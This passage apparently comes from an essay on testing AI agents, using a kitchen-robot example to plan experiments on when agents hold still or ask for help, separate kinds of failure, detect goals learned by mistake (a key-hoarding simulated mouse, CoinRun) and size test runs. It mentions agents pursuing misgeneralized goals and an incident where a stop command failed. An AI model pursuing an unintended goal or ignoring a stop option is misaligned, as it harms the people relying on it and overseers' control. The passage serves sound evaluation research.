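A better experiment would keep the random string but compare it with other inputs from the same starting positions. For the kitchen robot, it could vary three things:

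- the instruction, which could be a valid request, random letters, a request for a missing object, or a request that leaves out an important detail
- the danger, with the burner clear, covered by a towel, or already heating a pan of oil that someone needs to take off
- the robot's training, with or without examples of holding still and asking for help.

If an agent that never learned to stop or ask for help fails a test, the tester can't tell whether it failed to notice the problem or noticed it and had no suitable response. In one of the Claude incidents, the command to give up didn't work. The option to stop or ask for help therefore has to work, appear in training, and carry a smaller penalty than a bad guess. The test also has to include valid requests, because otherwise a robot that never moved would look perfect. The pan of hot oil is included because holding still can also be dangerous.

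Measurements should distinguish between kinds of failure. Jang and colleagues argue that failing to complete a task, touching nothing and not starting are different, and that only the last counts when the robot ought to wait. Testers can also score an agent on a goal they suspect it has learned by mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this with a simulated mouse that needed keys to open chests. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake, whereas its ordinary score would have shown only that it was doing badly.

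To measure predictability, observers would have to write down how often they expected each outcome before seeing the results. They could study the robot's responses to random letters and valid requests, then forecast what it would do when an object was missing. If their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who hadn't seen the responses to random letters, those responses would not have helped them predict the robot's behavior in the new situation.

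The three factors give 24 combinations. With 300 runs of each, or 7,200 in all, a combination with no failures would have a 95% upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a weaker standard, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, takes only 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two do. For an outcome as serious as a fire, even the 1% limit would be too high, so a real robot would also need safeguards that don't depend on its learned behaviour.

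Running more tests doesn't help if none of them includes the change that would expose the problem. CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, but a tester could have tried another 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right and found nothing wrong. Testers should therefore start by looking for things that never varied in the training data, such as the position of the coin or a burner that was always clear, and then change those.
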